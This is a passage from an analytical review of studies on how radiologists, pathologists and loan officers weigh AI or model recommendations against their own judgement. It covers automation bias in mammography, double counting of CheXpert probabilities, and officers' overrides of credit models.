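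One possible reason is that the readers could see how suspicious the software considered each spot. It displayed every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so readers may have found many of the marks more reassuring than alarming. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something for recall when they read it alone, but only two did with AI. Some readers may also have worried about a different part of the breast when reading alone, then felt reassured when the AI left it unmarked. The same reassurance would be harmful if the unmarked part contained a cancer.

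Taib's explanation is that readers gave false marks a quick, superficial look. Their pauses on these cases were slightly shorter with AI, averaging 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Quickly dismissing the marks can explain why they did no harm, but not why readers did better with AI than alone.

The order of the two rounds could explain that. Everyone read without AI first and with AI second, so any change in the readers' habits between rounds would look like an effect of the AI. Readers may have been unusually cautious when they first faced a difficult test, recalling almost anyone who might have cancer, and more relaxed the second time. Recalling fewer women would raise specificity and lower sensitivity, which is the pattern the study found.

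The recall rate fell by 32 percentage points for the cancers the AI missed, from 71% to 39%, and by 18 points for the healthy women with false marks, from 79% to 61%. If a general shift in habits had lowered both rates by 18 points, the AI's failure to mark the cancers would account for the other 14 points of the fall for the missed cancers. This estimate is rough because subtracting medians from two small sets of cases is imprecise, and because false marks may have kept some recalls from falling further.

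Some evidence also suggests that the order is not the whole explanation. Hall reports that the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, and a general change of habit would probably have shown up on the other cases too. Having half the readers start with AI would have separated the two explanations much better.

The order of the rounds also matters for the researchers' advice. They suggest that manufacturers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because human readers can dismiss false marks. This would be sensible if readers really are that good at dismissing them. If the rise in specificity came from the order of the rounds, the study gives much less reason to think that extra false marks would be harmless. Median reading time also rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more, and the researchers themselves warn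 against increasing the number of marks.

### Where radiologists look

Radiologists can search less of an image without finding less. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked closely at 9.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% without it, but when there was a cancer they spent longer on it (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4).

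The radiologists also became better at telling cancers from healthy cases. The probability that a reader would rate a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, known as the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but both of these changes could be due to chance.

In this study, the radiologists saw an overall risk category first and had to press a button to see the marks. Hall (2025) reports in *Mammography Study* that the researchers think radiologists began with their usual search and shifted their attention to the marked areas only after pressing the button. This would fit another of their measurements, which showed that the radiologists took about as long to first look at the cancer with AI (3.8 seconds) as without it (3.4 seconds). The marks seem to have affected how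 long they looked at a suspicious spot more than how quickly they found it.

The AI's overall category also affected the radiologists. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that a low score probably reassured them and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases, while a high score prompted a second look. Both responses make sense when the system is accurate. The AI alone did better than the radiologists did with its help, as the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, so they would have scored higher by trusting it more.

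The studies by Gommers and colleagues and by Taib and colleagues therefore conflict less than they first appear to. In both, radiologists let the AI guide their attention, which helped when the AI was usually right and probably hurt when the researchers had included AI mistakes in almost half of the test cases.

### Time pressure

The best evidence on time pressure comes from pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model. They did half the images in each round under a 10-second countdown.

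With percentages, a researcher can see a partial shift towards the AI's answer, as well as a complete switch. The study models the final estimate approximately as

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × AI estimate,

where *w* is the weight that the expert gives the AI. The fitted weight was 0.44. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would thus settle on about 29%. The difference can matter, because one common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Under the countdown the weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

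Giving the AI's estimate a weight near one half can be reasonable, although Rosbach and colleagues treat this shift as evidence of anchoring bias. If two estimates are about equally good and have different errors, averaging them is usually better than choosing either one. The experts' average error fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The better evidence of bias is that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, although by less.

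The researchers also counted how often an expert crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. This happened in 67 of 560 estimates. In 38 of those, the expert moved from the right side to the wrong side, which the paper calls an automation bias rate of about 7%. The rate must be higher among estimates where this error was possible, because in many of the 560 the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. But some experts would have crossed the threshold without AI, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. A second round without AI would have shown how often that happens.

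These harmful changes occurred 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. That comparison rests on only 38 estimates, and a 10-second countdown is not much like the pressure of a long worklist.

AI can relieve some of the time pressure, but its effect on reading time varies. In the aneurysm study, average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, even though half the scans had false findings. In the eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, reading time hardly changed.

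### Experience and fatigue

Experienced radiologists usually follow wrong advice less often, but the studies differ on how much experience helps. The specialist neuroradiologists in Munich were no more worried about false aneurysms with AI than without it. The very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In Pesapane's experiment, when wrong advice appeared first, the least experienced radiologists followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced followed it 30.0% of the time.

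Differences between the tasks may explain some of this disagreement. A specialist can follow a marked artery through the scan and recognise a harmless loop, but no feature of a mammogram shows as clearly whether it should be rated 2 or 3. The most experienced groups in these three studies also had only three, five and two members, so one unusually sceptical radiologist could change the result considerably.

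Experience also seems to protect radiologists less when the AI misses a finding than when it marks a false one. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed. Several radiologists in the aneurysm study said they weren't very concerned about missed aneurysms because they assumed the manufacturer had designed the software to catch nearly all of them. In an editorial that Hall (2026) quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice if a software update makes it worse.

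None of these experiments compared rested radiologists with tired ones. Dratsch's participants read faster as the session went on, perhaps because they were getting used to the task, trusting the suggestions more or getting tired. It is reasonable to expect tired radiologists to rely more on AI, since it saves them effort, but these studies don't measure how much more.

### How far the results apply to practice

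Sánchez classes the mammography studies by Dratsch and Taib as signals, meaning that they suggest an effect but do not establish its size. In Dratsch's simulation, the AI suggested the wrong category in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than systems in clinical use do. Pesapane's team altered real outputs by one category to make the errors look plausible, but real systems also make errors that radiologists can learn to recognise, such as mistaking surgical staples for bleeding.

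How often the AI errs determines whether the losses outweigh the gains. Suppose the AI marks 90 of every 100 cancers and misses 10. At the rates Taib found, readers would detect about seven of those 10 without AI and four with it, a loss of three. They would make up for this if the marks helped them find just over three more of the other 90, an improvement of about 3.6 percentage points. If the AI missed 30 cancers, readers would lose almost 10 and need an improvement of about 14 points on the remaining 70. In the MASAI trial, sensitivity was higher with AI support than without it, so the gains there appear to have outweighed any such losses.

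Cancer is also much rarer in real screening than in the tests, which could make missing marks more dangerous. Wolfe notes that only about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer, and that people miss more targets when targets are rare. If half the cases in an experiment are cancer, a radiologist has good reason to keep looking after the AI finds nothing. That reason is much weaker in screening, where the radiologist may have just read a hundred normal mammograms and the AI is nearly always right when it marks nothing.

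The participants also knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes. In practice, radiologists afraid of missing a cancer might search more carefully than they do in a test, and fear of a lawsuit might lead them to recommend follow-up for marks they do not believe.

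## How radiologists weigh an AI probability against their own judgement

The breast-imaging and aneurysm experiments tested how radiologists respond to a wrong mark or category, not how much weight they give to AI output in general or how much it deserves. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated both in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using an AI that displays a probability for each possible finding on a chest X-ray. They concluded that radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight and treated it as new evidence, although much of it repeated what the radiologists had already seen.

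### The experiment

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read the chest X-rays of 324 former Stanford patients. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were staff radiologists at VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare system. About 60% had worked with AI tools before.

The AI was CheXpert, a model that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image. Radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. The radiologists read some X-rays with only the image, some with the AI's predictions added, some with the clinical history added and some with both.

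For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to estimate its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something abnormal in the heart or the centre of the chest). Before starting, they looked at 50 example X-rays with CheXpert's predictions and had to answer questions about the tool correctly.

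Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so comparing one group that has AI with another that doesn't would take a very large number of them. Having the same person read the same X-ray twice avoids this, but the person may remember it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used three designs:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists each read 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
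- 35 radiologists each read 50 patients without AI and then read the same 50 again with it.

The third design can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look. In the second design, radiologists' answers moved towards a prediction they could see but not towards one from an earlier session, so memory does not seem to have been a serious problem.

This experiment measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, who read every X-ray with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

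### An accurate AI that did not help on average

By the panel's standard, CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect score. The best possible combination of a radiologist's unaided answer and CheXpert's reached 0.88, so most radiologists could have improved a good deal by using the predictions.

The AI's predictions did not make the radiologists detectably more accurate. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's probability was from the panel's verdict, which was either 0 or 1. With only the X-ray, the average distance was 0.226. The clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, a change that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a small improvement, but probably not one larger than about 0.005. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the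 predictions.

Seeing CheXpert's predictions influenced the radiologists, shrinking the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by about 18%. When CheXpert put the probability of a finding below 20%, the radiologists' answers moved closer to the panel's verdict. When it gave a probability in the middle of the range, their answers moved further from the verdict and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Very few patients had predictions above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about those cases.

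The researchers also sorted the cases by the radiologists' answers without AI. The AI's predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is weaker evidence because a radiologist who first answers 2% can hardly go lower, so a second answer will tend to be higher even if the AI has no influence. Sorting the cases by CheXpert's prediction avoids this problem.

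Middling AI predictions made radiologists' judgements worse on average. A radiologist who understood exactly what a prediction was worth could have avoided this by disregarding uninformative ones, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake in how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement.

### The updating model

Their model assumes that a radiologist starts from her own judgement, adds the AI's evidence and gives each a certain weight. It uses odds instead of probabilities, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio. A ratio of 4 means that a given prediction is four times as common among patients who have the finding as among those who don't.

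Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then attaches a weight to each part:

log-odds after advice = *b* × (log-likelihood ratio of the AI signal) + *d* × (own log-odds).

A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The model allows two departures from Bayes' rule.

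*Automation neglect* means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own (*b* smaller than *d*). The paper calls the reverse *automation bias*, a narrower, numerical use of that term.

The other is double counting, or "signal dependence neglect" in the paper. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a probability of 10% because of it. If CheXpert's prediction is high because of the same shadow, and she treats that prediction as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice.

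Automation neglect alone cannot explain the harm. Suppose a radiologist judges her own evidence correctly and knows what the AI adds, but gives it too little weight. Her estimate then moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If this small move is enough to change her decision about follow-up, the full move would have changed it too, so every change she makes is an improvement. Double counting can cause harm because it can move her estimate too far or in the wrong direction.

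### What the researchers estimated

The researchers fitted the model to 11,420 pairs of readings by the 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without AI. To learn what each AI prediction added to the radiologist's own reading, they trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the radiologist's unaided answers and the AI's predictions.

They then compared a version of the model in which radiologists double count with two versions in which radiologists allow for the overlap. The double-counting version fitted far better, with a misfit score of 3, against 29 and 32 for the others. Its estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence but gave it only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence warrants.

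Radiologists lowered their probabilities on average when CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent. This counts against the simpler explanation that radiologists, fearing a lawsuit over a missed finding, report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's. A radiologist who did that would never lower her answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of airspace opacity at 10%, and CheXpert gives 41%. If CheXpert's probabilities are accurate and about 15% of patients have the finding, which is close to the rate in the study, a prediction of 41% taken alone has a likelihood ratio of about 4.

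But the radiologist has already seen the shadow that raised the prediction. Among patients with such a shadow, those who have the finding might usually get a prediction higher than 41%. A prediction of 41% would then be mild evidence against the finding, with a likelihood ratio of, say, 0.8 given what she has already seen.

| | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Her own judgement | 1/9 = 0.111 | 10% |
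| Correct answer | 0.111 × 0.8 = 0.089 | about 8% |
| Her own judgement with *d* = 0.88 | 0.111^0.88 = 0.145 | 12.6% |
| Fitted radiologist, with *b* = 0.26 as well | 0.145 × 4^0.26 = 0.207 | about 17% |
| Double counting with both weights at 1 | 0.111 × 4 = 0.444 | about 31% |

The prediction should have lowered her probability slightly, but her probability rises to 17%. Part of the increase would occur whatever the prediction was, because *d* is below 1 and the model therefore moves her own judgement towards 50%, from 10% to 12.6%. The rest of the increase comes from treating the prediction as new evidence.

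Her low weight on the AI limits her error in this case. If she had given it full weight, double counting would have taken her estimate to 31%. Advising radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore make this kind of error worse unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

Whether the patient is affected depends on the radiologist's threshold for recommending follow-up. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, which implies a threshold probability of about one third. At 17%, most would still not recommend follow-up. If the radiologist had started at 25%, however, the same prediction would have raised her estimate to about 35%, above the threshold, when the correct estimate would have been 21%.

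### How well the explanation holds up

In 22.5% of the readings, as in the example, the prediction taken alone pointed one way and the information it added pointed the other. In these cases, the AI moved the radiologists' answers 0.042 further from the panel's verdict. In another 52.4%, the prediction pointed the right way but looked stronger than it was, and answers got worse by 0.032. In the remaining 25.1%, it pointed the right way without looking too strong, and answers improved by 0.095. Weighted by how common they were, the three effects add up to a worsening of about 0.002, which is why the average effect of the AI was close to zero.

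The double-counting model predicts harm and benefit in the right groups, but the effects it predicts are too small. In the last group, it predicts an improvement of only 0.018, about a fifth of the actual improvement. The groups also depend partly on the radiologists' unaided answers, so some of the differences may come from ordinary variation between two readings. Double counting is probably part of the explanation, but other causes may contribute.

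The estimates of the weights are less certain than the finding of double counting. When the researchers included all the specific findings for which CheXpert gave a prediction, *b* was again 0.26 but *d* was 1.07. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would end at 12% instead of 17%, so her estimate would still have moved in the wrong direction.

Correcting the radiologists' unaided probabilities made a bigger difference. People don't always use a slider accurately, and among patients to whom someone assigns a 10% probability, 20% may have the finding. After Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for this, *b* was 0.60 and *d* was 0.64. The double-counting version still fitted best, but radiologists now seemed to give the AI's evidence almost as much weight as their own. The claim that they undervalue the AI relative to themselves therefore depends heavily on treating their slider answers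 as accurate. The researchers had preregistered the main comparison of readings with and without AI, but not this part of the analysis.

### Why other experiments find over-reliance

This result seems to conflict with the study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, but this is partly because the studies measured different things. Over-reliance concerns only the cases where the AI is wrong, whereas automation neglect compares the weight people give the AI with the weight they should give it across all cases.

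A radiologist can follow wrong AI advice even while giving it about a quarter of its apparent weight. Suppose she puts the probability of a finding at 20%, the patient doesn't have it, and the AI gives a strong false signal with a likelihood ratio of 20. At the fitted weights, her probability rises to about 39%. This is above the threshold of one third, so she recommends follow-up that the patient doesn't need.

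The form of the advice also affects how closely radiologists appear to follow it. A radiologist who gives a probability on a slider can move from 10% to 17% without changing her decision. Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category and had to choose one themselves, so they couldn't move part of the way towards the AI's answer. If a radiologist is hesitating between categories 2 and 3, even a little trust in the AI is enough to decide her choice. An experiment that records only categories will count this as following the AI completely.

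Dratsch and Pesapane also inserted the errors in their studies deliberately. An inserted wrong category looks like a correct one, so following it was often reasonable given what the radiologists knew. CheXpert produced its own errors, and a radiologist could at least see that a prediction of 45% was uncertain. Worryingly, these visibly uncertain predictions were the ones that did harm.

Natural errors can also produce strong over-reliance, as they did in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, where readers had to decide what the absence of a mark meant. The radiologists who used CheXpert did not face quite the same problem, because it gives a probability for every finding on its list. Their answers improved on average when the probability was low, but they may still have missed disease in some patients because CheXpert had rated it unlikely.

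The weight of 0.26 is an average. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated a weight for each radiologist and found that these varied, so a group that underweights the AI on average may include individuals who rely on it too much.

### Which radiologists gain from AI

On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI than without it. About half would do better by chance if the AI made no difference to any of them, so this figure alone doesn't show that some radiologists use AI well and others badly.

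In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed data on 140 of the radiologists and 15 diagnostic tasks. They found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited from AI assistance. In the mammography and aneurysm studies, by contrast, less experienced radiologists were usually more influenced by wrong advice. Being easily influenced also helps when the advice is right, so experience could affect how radiologists respond to AI without predicting their overall gain.

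Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a pattern among all 227 radiologists by looking together at their accuracy without AI and their calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches her accuracy. For example, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time but 98% confident on average is not well calibrated. Martin had earlier helped find the same pattern among online participants who judged whether people in photographs were over 21.

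Among radiologists with similar calibration, less accurate ones gained more from AI, with the gain shrinking by about 0.7 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical difference between radiologists) of extra accuracy. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, better-calibrated ones gained more, by about 0.5 points per standard deviation. Both patterns make sense, since a less accurate radiologist has more errors to correct, and a well-calibrated one should be better at judging when to defer to the AI. More accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated, so the two effects partly offset each other when each trait is examined alone, and calibration alone did not predict how much a radiologist gained.

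These differences are small, but not relative to the average gain from AI. Martin found that accuracy over the 15 tasks rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. The differences are also only associations, so they don't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own confidence better would help them use AI. The result for calibration was no longer statistically significant in several of his checks, including one that used a different measure of calibration and one limited to the 159 radiologists who never saw a patient twice.

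The way he scored answers may explain much of his average gain of half a point, which could reconcile it with the result that AI did not help. He counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the panel's, and he included many findings that few patients have, so someone who called every finding absent would be right more than 90% of the time. If a radiologist drops a doubtful finding because of a low prediction from CheXpert, her score will usually improve.

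### An older model, remote readers and a panel's verdict

CheXpert is an academic model from 2019, and radiologists might respond differently to a better one. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* reports that all 24 physicians improved when they used another chest X-ray system. Their average area under the curve rose from 0.773 to 0.874. The images, findings and readers were different, so the larger gain may not be due to the quality of the AI. A better model would not necessarily prevent double counting either, because its prediction would still be based on the same image the radiologist sees.

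The radiologists worked remotely on old cases, and no patient depended on their answers, but they seem to have made a normal effort. Their accuracy without AI was about the same as that of the Stanford radiologists who originally read the X-rays, and offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Giving probabilities with a slider is a more serious departure from practice, since radiologists normally write a report in words and rarely state a probability. They were also new to CheXpert. A radiologist who uses the same system every day for years might learn to recognise when its prediction adds nothing to what she has already noticed, and Agarwal and colleagues call for longer studies of training and experience.

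CheXpert's advantage over most of the radiologists in this experiment depends most on the panel whose answers served as the standard. CheXpert was better than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the five specialists. When the researchers replaced the specialists' answers with the average unaided answers of the other participants, it was better than only 43% to 48%.

The finding that the AI predictions did not help much is more robust, because it holds under several standards. Judged against the other participants' unaided readings, radiologists' answers were worse by 0.008 or 0.019 when they saw the predictions, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. This standard somewhat favours unaided answers because it was made from unaided readings. Judged against the panel's average probability instead of its yes-or-no verdict, answers improved by 0.006 with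 the predictions. When the researchers kept only the cases on which the panel had a clear opinion, answers were worse by 0.007.

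## When loan officers override a credit model

Unlike a radiologist reading an X-ray with CheXpert, a loan officer who has talked to the applicant usually knows something the model does not. In *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of German consumer lending, a bank adviser describes a couple in which the husband had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but the bank's system treated him as having no income.

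In a case like this, the data are correct but incomplete. An officer may also notice that the data are wrong, because the applicant misread the form or whoever helped fill it in wanted the loan approved. But officers also override a model to meet an approval target, to favour someone they feel close to, or because they think they know better. Lenders seldom record the reason, so researchers mostly infer it from the circumstances and how the loan turned out.

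### Where the machine does better

Liu studied a Chinese small-business lender that had no algorithm for rating borrowers. Its officers read the coded file, phoned the borrower if they wanted more information, and decided how much to lend. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate. Liu trained a model to predict repayment, using part of a set of more than 30,000 loans, and calculated that profit would have risen by at least 38% if the lender had given larger loans to the borrowers the model predicted were most likely to repay.

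In the model, 147 variables helped to predict repayment, while individual officers used only 25 to 56 and mostly just added them up. Officers also overreacted to strikingly bad accounting figures. Of the borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had such a figure in their file, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. This likelihood ratio of about 1.8 would raise a 10% risk of default to between 16% and 17%. The officers lent as if the risk were higher, so these loans were too small.

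Loan officers were better at gathering information. The part of their decisions that the coded file could not explain reflected soft information, and it strongly predicted how loans turned out. An unusual figure in the accounts made officers misjudge the file, but it also prompted them to gather more soft information.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared human and algorithmic underwriting of car loans in a randomised experiment. Algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but as loans became riskier and more complex, the humans' results fell sharply while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. The gap was also wider around the underwriting thresholds where the underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues explain in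 their account of the experiment that human underwriters had an incentive to price loans too low in order to win the customer.

At this lender, people did worst on the hard cases, which is evidence against the common assumption that lenders should automate the easy cases and give the hard ones to a person. But the experiment compared people with a machine, so it doesn't show how those people would have done if they had seen the machine's recommendation.

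### A slider for the lender's own judgement

In their slider experiment, Costello and colleagues tested whether lenders do better with more room to depart from a model. The lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to assess one by one.

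At the end of November 2018, a random half of the 428 suppliers got a slider on each customer's page, set to the recommended credit line. An email told them to move it if they had their own information about the customer. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers had never followed the model closely. The amount they lent differed from the recommended line by 62% on average. After the slider appeared, this gap grew 18% more among suppliers who had it than among those who did not. The suppliers with the slider did not detectably lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and overall moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

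Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The whole improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the rest with listed companies or with private companies that were on social media, presumably because the model already had enough information about those companies.

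This result is easier to reconcile with the car-loan experiment if we separate borrowers with few records from those with complicated records. A supplier who has dealt with a small firm for years may know things about it that no database contains. But someone reading a long and contradictory credit history has the same data as the model and is worse at combining them.

Suppliers with the slider did worse than the others on customers that several suppliers were competing for. Their sales orders grew 68% more than the other group's, so some may have knowingly accepted late payment to win business. The model doesn't account for that trade-off because it predicts only whether a customer will pay on time. However, Costello and colleagues could not trace the extra orders to particular customers, and 68% is a surprisingly large effect for two months.

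There are other reasons for caution. Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. They did not register in advance which customer groups they would compare, although they chose groups suggested by earlier research on lending. Costello also served on the company's advisory board.

### What the Zhejiang officers added

Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring what officers add to a model's recommendations in ordinary work. They analysed 18,490 of the loans that the Zhejiang company made in 2024, which 24 officers had approved. For each loan, they compared the profit on the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit on the model's. The officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan on the model's terms. The average gain was only 209 yuan for every 100,000 yuan lent, and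 the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

An officer can reduce the lender's profit even if the borrower repays in full. Suppose the model recommends lending 100,000 yuan at 18% and the officer lends 130,000 at 13%. Before the lender's cost of funds, a year's interest falls from 18,000 yuan to 16,900. If the officer had charged 15%, it would have risen to 19,500. The Zhejiang officers usually lent more than the model recommended and charged less, and loan size explained most of the difference in profit. Their average credit line was 27% larger than the model's, so a 9% gain is less impressive if the company could have lent the extra money to someone else.

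The model had recommended denying 61% of these loans, but the comparison can't show how often the officers were right to approve them. No one can observe what the company would have earned by following the model, so Chen and colleagues assume that it would have lent the model's suggested amount to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate. They also assume that those borrowers would have repaid as well or as badly as the officer's borrower did. The model's estimated profit therefore includes a repaid loan when the officer approves a good borrower and a loss when he approves a bad one. The overridden loans did earn less than those that both the model and the officer approved.

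Outright losses were too rare to study separately. The company pursues late payers first by phone and then in person. It may contact their relatives and business associates to shame them into paying, and it sues if that fails. China has no personal bankruptcy, so the company nearly always gets at least its principal back. The same generosity might have much worse results at a lender with weaker means of collection.

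The data are more informative about when officers do better or worse. For each circumstance, the table compares loans where it applied with loans where it didn't, using Chen and colleagues' estimates converted into yuan per 100,000 lent.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in what the officer added |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote unusually long notes | 25.3% | +370 |
| Notes discuss the business's prospects | 14.1% | +220 |
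| Notes record support from the family | 12.7% | +460 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +220 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Customer officer works in a remote province | 12.6% | −600 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,470 |
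| Officer asked for documents the model had already used | 17.6% | −480 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 25.6% | −230 |
| Officer approved the loan around a holiday | 5.0% | −380 |

The first five rows concern soft information. One officer wrote that the borrower's son strongly supported the family business and might help repay the loan. Another noted that a rise in debt came from renovating the family home, which was now finished. Officers added more when their notes contained such information, but the differences are small compared with the usual variation between loans.

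Officers added much less on loans to people from their own home town, which suggests favouritism. They may know more about people from there, which could have helped in the same way. The company assigns applications at random, so officers could not have sought these borrowers out. In the remote provinces, the problem is probably that loan officers make fewer checks in person because the trip is long. They are supposed to visit the customer officers who prepare applications and make sure they aren't misrepresenting borrowers.

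Chen and colleagues attribute the next losses to algorithm aversion, but their evidence is indirect. The company tags borrowers with several lenders as complicated cases. The model should have an advantage there, so the researchers reason that an officer who changes its terms anyway must be reluctant to defer to it. But the officer may not realise that he is worse than the model at such cases. Asking again for the business permit or financial statements is even more ambiguous, because a careful officer who suspected an error in the data would do the same. The effect of these repeat requests was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers included all the circumstances at once.

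Fatigue is also inferred, from the time of approval. The busiest hours were 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon. The estimates imply that officers added almost nothing in those hours, about 40 yuan of profit per 100,000, compared with roughly 270 at other times. They may have accepted the model's terms with little thought, or they may have changed them carelessly, with good and bad changes cancelling out. Only the first would be over-reliance, and the profit figures can't distinguish the two.

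### Pay and approval targets

The Zhejiang company deliberately pressured its loan officers to approve loans. It displayed everyone's progress in real time on a large screen in the meeting room, and the number of approvals was a critical target for the department. An officer who fell behind had a reason to approve marginal borrowers whatever the model recommended.

Until 1 July 2024, the company's formal assessment of loan officers did not explicitly consider whether loans went bad. From that date, the company gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on those approved in the previous 12 months.

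Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year. After the change, officers benefited more from what they learned about a business's prospects and the family's support. The losses associated with shared home towns and remote provinces shrank and were no longer statistically significant. But officers who were behind their colleagues did even worse than before, as did those who faced borrowers with several lenders or asked for documents again. The effects of busy hours and holidays appeared only in the second half of the year. This may be because officers who now had to answer for defaults worked harder on each case and trusted their own judgement more, even where it was worse than the model's.

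At about the same time, the company separated the loan department from the one that recruits borrowers. The officers also had six more months of experience with the model. Without a comparison group, we can't be sure that the new evaluation caused any of these shifts.

A randomised experiment in Egypt gives firmer evidence that pay affects lending decisions. In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, Jung (2025) asked 720 loan officers from 29 microfinance institutions to decide on real past applications whose outcomes were known. The officers worked from printed sheets listing details such as income, credit score and late payments, and each judged ten applications in the first round. Jung randomly changed the applicants' names so that the same application appeared to come from a man for some officers and a woman for others.

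Without any intervention, officers approved 75.2% of applications with a man's name and 70.8% with a woman's. Nearly all of this gap came from weak applications. The gap was 9.6 percentage points for loans that had defaulted and 11.1 for borrowers with a record of late repayment, but there was no clear gap for loans that had been repaid. The officers were therefore mostly too lenient with men who were poor risks, rather than too strict with creditworthy women.

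All the officers earned 10 Egyptian pounds for approving a loan that was repaid and 15 for rejecting one that defaulted, and lost matching amounts for the opposite mistakes. When Jung doubled these amounts for a random group, the gender gap closed. Officers in that group became more accurate on applications with men's names and seem to have spent longer on each decision. Showing officers their scores on a test of unconscious associations between gender and career had no clear effect by itself.

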